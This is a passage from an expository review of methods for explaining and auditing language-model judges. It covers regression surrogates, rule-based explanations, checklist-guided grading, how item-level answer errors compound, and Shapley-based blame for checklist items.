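Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected 50,013 pairs of answers to the same request and had 21 language models choose the better answer in each pair. They also asked each model to compare the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, humour and verbosity. Each model made every comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. An attribute scores +1 if the model found more of it in answer A both times, −1 if it found more in answer B both times, and 0 otherwise.

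For each judge, they then fitted a logistic regression to the judge's own choices:

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is the reading for attribute $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Cao and colleagues use the term *linear explainability* for the share of a judge's verdicts that such a sum predicts correctly on pairs not used to fit it. This is the same as fidelity, because it measures agreement with the judge, whether or not the judge chose the better answer.

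They report it for four judges, before and after receiving a written rubric with six criteria. Both columns use the attribute readings from before the rubric.

| Judge | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 79.4% | 76.2% |

In a wider comparison of 19 judges without rubrics, the sums predicted 82.2% of verdicts on average, ranging from 71.8% to 87.0%. Cao and colleagues left out two very small models that chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time when comparing attributes.

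Guessing would match about half of the verdicts, but another judge's verdict is a tougher baseline. Any two of the 19 judges chose the same answer in 77.1% of pairs on average, and the 87 comparisons predict a judge's verdicts only about five percentage points better than that. Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's weights with those of a single judge, Qwen3.5-27B, while keeping each judge's own attribute readings. The sums still matched 79.9% of verdicts, so fitting the weights to each judge had added 2.3 points.

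The weights capture real differences between judges, even if these change few decisions. When Cao and colleagues fitted a judge's weights on separate halves of the data, the two sets nearly matched, while the weights of different judges were less alike. Following instructions had more weight than a correct final answer for Gemma-4-31B, and empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma-3-27B. But many of the 87 attributes overlap. Verbosity, elaboration and level of detail usually rise together, so a regression can move weight from one to another without changing its predictions much, just as the clinic's surrogate could use the registration date in place of the interpreter field.

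Nobody knows how much of the missing 18% a better surrogate could recover. Unlike most trained classifiers, a language model may change its verdict when the order of the answers is reversed, but Cao and colleagues asked for each overall verdict only once. If a judge reversed 10% of its verdicts when asked again, even a perfect surrogate would match at most about 95% of them. A weighted sum will also miss preferences that depend on the request, such as favouring brevity in a quick factual answer but not in a tutorial.

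The fitted sum isn't an integer checklist, because its weights are decimals and it has far too many items. It might help someone understand the judge, but it would be an inefficient replacement, since it takes 174 language model calls for each pair, compared with one for the judge's own verdict.

### Six or twelve attributes

Cao and colleagues did test shorter lists, but they fitted them to a different target, the *reference labels* that came with each of their 17 datasets. These labels record which answer people, another model or a benchmark's answer key marked as better. The shorter lists use the same attribute readings from the judge, with new weights fitted to the labels. The table shows accuracy against the labels on new pairs.

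| Judge | Judge's own verdict | 6 attributes | 12 attributes | 87 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.0% |

Using six attributes came within about 1.4 points of using all 87, and using twelve came within half a point. With six or more, the sum also predicted the labels better than the judge that supplied its readings, much as a regression had predicted better than Goldberg's clinicians.

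This is good evidence that a short list can replace a judge, but we learn little from it about whether a short list can describe one. The six attributes were those with the largest weights for predicting the labels. If the labels favour short answers and the judge favours long ones, a sum fitted to the labels gives verbosity a negative weight, and anyone who read it as a description of the judge would get the judge's preference backwards. To measure how faithfully a six-item list describes the judge, researchers would have to choose and weight the items using the judge's own verdicts. Cao and colleagues have the data to do this but don't report having done it.

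Each dataset had its own list of six attributes, with its own weights. One list for all of them would have worked poorly, because picking the more verbose answer typically matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another. A single list would have to add points for verbosity in the first and subtract them in the second, so it would need an extra item to distinguish the datasets.

### Other attempts to describe a judge

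Some judges score a text on several criteria and then give an overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how closely the verdict follows from the scores, which it calls *schematic adherence*. It regresses the verdict on the criterion scores, once as a plain weighted sum and once with squares and products of pairs of scores, and keeps the higher $R^2$. The result was 0.74 for GPT-4o mini and 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. With an $R^2$ of 0.10, the typical prediction error is 95% as large as the spread of the verdicts. A card listing that judge's official criteria would look like a description of how it grades but would explain little of the variation in its verdicts, whatever points the card assigned. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise rather than the effect of a hidden criterion.

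Rules are an alternative to weights. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studied two language models used as judges to label requests as harmful or harmless. For each request, another model suggests reasons for either label, and a program finds the words that most affected the judge's decision. The method keeps a reason only if those words support it. For example, one judge labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful despite the cooking context, and the explanation was "cutting off heads". The method then merges similar reasons into general rules.

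The rules' fidelity to the first judge ranged from 71% to 98% across seven datasets. Their fidelity to the second was 97% on two of the datasets but 57% on another. The highest figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, the 98% comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a rule that labelled every request harmful might do just as well. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fidelity to the same judge was 74%.

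A fixed list of attributes and a list of official criteria can both leave out features that the judge responds to. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for such features by testing a *reward model*, a model that scores answers so that developers can train another model to write better ones. It compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers, proposes a concrete difference that might explain the gap, and tests it by editing the text. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing the feature lowers it. The image cards failed this kind of edit test. *RewardExplainer* uses it to choose the items, but doesn't combine them into a weighted total.

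### Checklists that guide a judge

Most published checklists for language models guide a judge instead of serving as its surrogate. Their designers give the judge a list of questions and turn its answers into a verdict. This changes what the judge does, so the checklist doesn't describe how the judge decided without it. The same applies to RocketEval, although it can look very much like a fitted card because, as *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes it, it generates yes/no items and then reweights them to get a final score.

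Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how large the change can be in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. In their main experiment, a language model graded reports on security problems in 12 invented cloud-computing systems, checking each report against a list of the problems actually present. Of the 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 had a planted flaw, such as a missed or exaggerated problem. A report passed only if the model answered "yes" to every item. In the terms used here, each item was worth one point and the threshold equalled the number of items.

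The study compared six human-written checklist items per system with twelve generated by a language model, and also varied the format and the judge. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

| Items | Yes/no checklist | Same items as a paragraph | Each item scored 1 to 5 | Checklist, across three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.8–100% |
| Generated | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0–4.2% |

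Both lists caught every flawed report. The generated one also failed nearly all the correct reports, because it required things nobody had asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The number of items doesn't explain the difference, since the generated list's first four items alone passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

The hand-written list had an advantage because its author knew which flaws to expect. In a later test, Asgari and colleagues added to each system a real problem that the author hadn't planned for. The hand-written items caught none of the 12 reports that failed to mention the added problem.

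The finding that the judge hardly matters is less secure than the finding about content, because all three judges were Claude models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge whether answers were accurate, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Even the Claude judges diverged when Asgari and colleagues gave them a vague 1-to-5 scale and counted only a 5 as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Specific yes/no questions may leave judges less room to differ, but that needs testing with models from several companies.

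A second dataset allows a direct comparison of guided and unguided verdicts. It contains answers and summaries based on source documents, and human annotators had marked 80 of these responses as faithful to the source. The judge passed 80.6% of the faithful responses without a checklist and 41.2% with ten generic items. In two runs, the guided judge failed 29 and 34 faithful responses that it had passed unguided, and it never passed one that it had failed unguided. The two sets of verdicts therefore agreed on only about 60% of the faithful responses. An auditor who took the ten items to be the judge's normal standards would think the judge far stricter than it was.

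Guidance can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a checklist and 42.9% with items that a language model had written from the request alone. Their method splits broad items into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or point the wrong way. Accuracy with the resulting lists was 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with the best weighting. Choosing good items mattered far more than weighting them, which is consistent with Dawes's work. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that, in generated checklists that had made a judge agree less with people, about 40% of the items were harmful individually.

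The rubric experiment by Cao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. After the four judges received six explicit criteria, their verdicts became 2.6 to 3.5 points harder to predict from their earlier attribute readings. The judges may have begun to read the attributes differently, or to combine them in a way that a weighted sum can't express.

### When a model answers the items

A receptionist can look up whether a patient is under 26, but a language model has to judge whether a reply is "clear" and may get it wrong. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of items. If the model answers each item correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every item right on a six-item list in $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of cases, and on a ten-item list in about 60%.

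Models may be less accurate on real items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had five models answer yes/no items about chemistry answers and health chatbots' replies, and the models matched the human labels 70% to 81% of the time. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which grades software specifications, a single model agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of items. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%, so some items have no clear answer. A model that answers each item correctly 90% of the time gets all six right in 53% of cases, and one that is correct 75% of the time does so in 18%.

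Many of these errors won't move the total across the threshold. The table shows how often the decision is wrong, depending on how many items truly apply. It assumes six one-point items, each answered correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors.

| Items that truly apply | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.01% |
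| 2 | 1.3% | under 0.01% |

With a threshold of 4, errors on individual items rarely change the result for a text that meets all six, but they do so more often for one that meets three or four. With a threshold of 6, a single error fails a text that meets every item. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one "no" on a generated checklist, without changing any of the answers, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%, though a looser threshold can let more flawed reports through. Unequal points also make a checklist more sensitive to errors, because one error on a 3-point item changes the total as much as three errors on 1-point items.

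The total absorbs less when the errors tend to occur together. Shen and colleagues give a bound on the chance of a wrong verdict, which in simplified form is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right).$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each item points towards the right verdict, and $\Sigma$ records how much the items' errors vary and how they vary together. If $m$ equally good items have equal weights and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the bound is the same as for $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent items. Six items with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.4 independent ones, and no number of such items is worth more than 3.3. This is why Shen and colleagues give overlapping items less weight.

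An answering model that makes the same error every time can still be good enough for a surrogate, which only has to predict the judge, but not for a checklist meant to enforce a standard. Suppose the model says that a reply "cites a source" whenever the reply contains a link. If the clinic's judge favours replies with links, a checklist fitted to those answers will predict the judge well, and the wrong answers won't lower its fidelity. But they will mislead anyone who believes the item's wording.

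### What an evaluator can still check

An evaluator can read the questions, points and threshold without trusting any model. Reading them would have been enough to find the main fault in the generated security checklist, since anyone who knew the task could see that it didn't call for recommendations. The evaluator can also answer a sample of items by hand and compare the answers with a model's, which is much easier for "Does the report name the exposed storage account?" than for "Is the report insightful?".

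With labelled texts, the evaluator can also work out which items wrongly fail correct texts. When a text must pass every item, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failure equally among the items that the judge answered "no". If items A and B both fail a report, each gets half. They prove that an item's share equals its *Shapley value*, its average effect on the verdict when the items are added to the list in random order. An item's total share over correct reports measures how much it contributes to wrongly failing them, and its total over flawed reports measures how much it contributes to catching them. An item must stay on the list if it is the only one that catches some flawed report.

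Asking a language model to tidy a checklist is no substitute for revising it using labelled reports. When Asgari and colleagues had models repeatedly review both hand-written items and items the models had written, the models deleted 186 of them. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other item caught, and only 2 had ever wrongly failed a correct one. Four rounds of review by one model cut the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written list from 97.2% to 5.6%. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised that share for a generated list from 5.6% to more than 80%.

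An evaluator could use the same calculation to test a surrogate by replacing the labels with the original judge's verdicts. Blame would then show which items fail texts that the judge accepts. Asgari and colleagues didn't try this, but it needs only the judge's pass or fail verdict on each text and the answers to the items.

Checking the answers with a second model is risky, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the items on which Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, was most confidently wrong. Other models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the human labels for these items may have been wrong. Even so, a person has to answer at least some of the items, since agreement between models may be a shared error.
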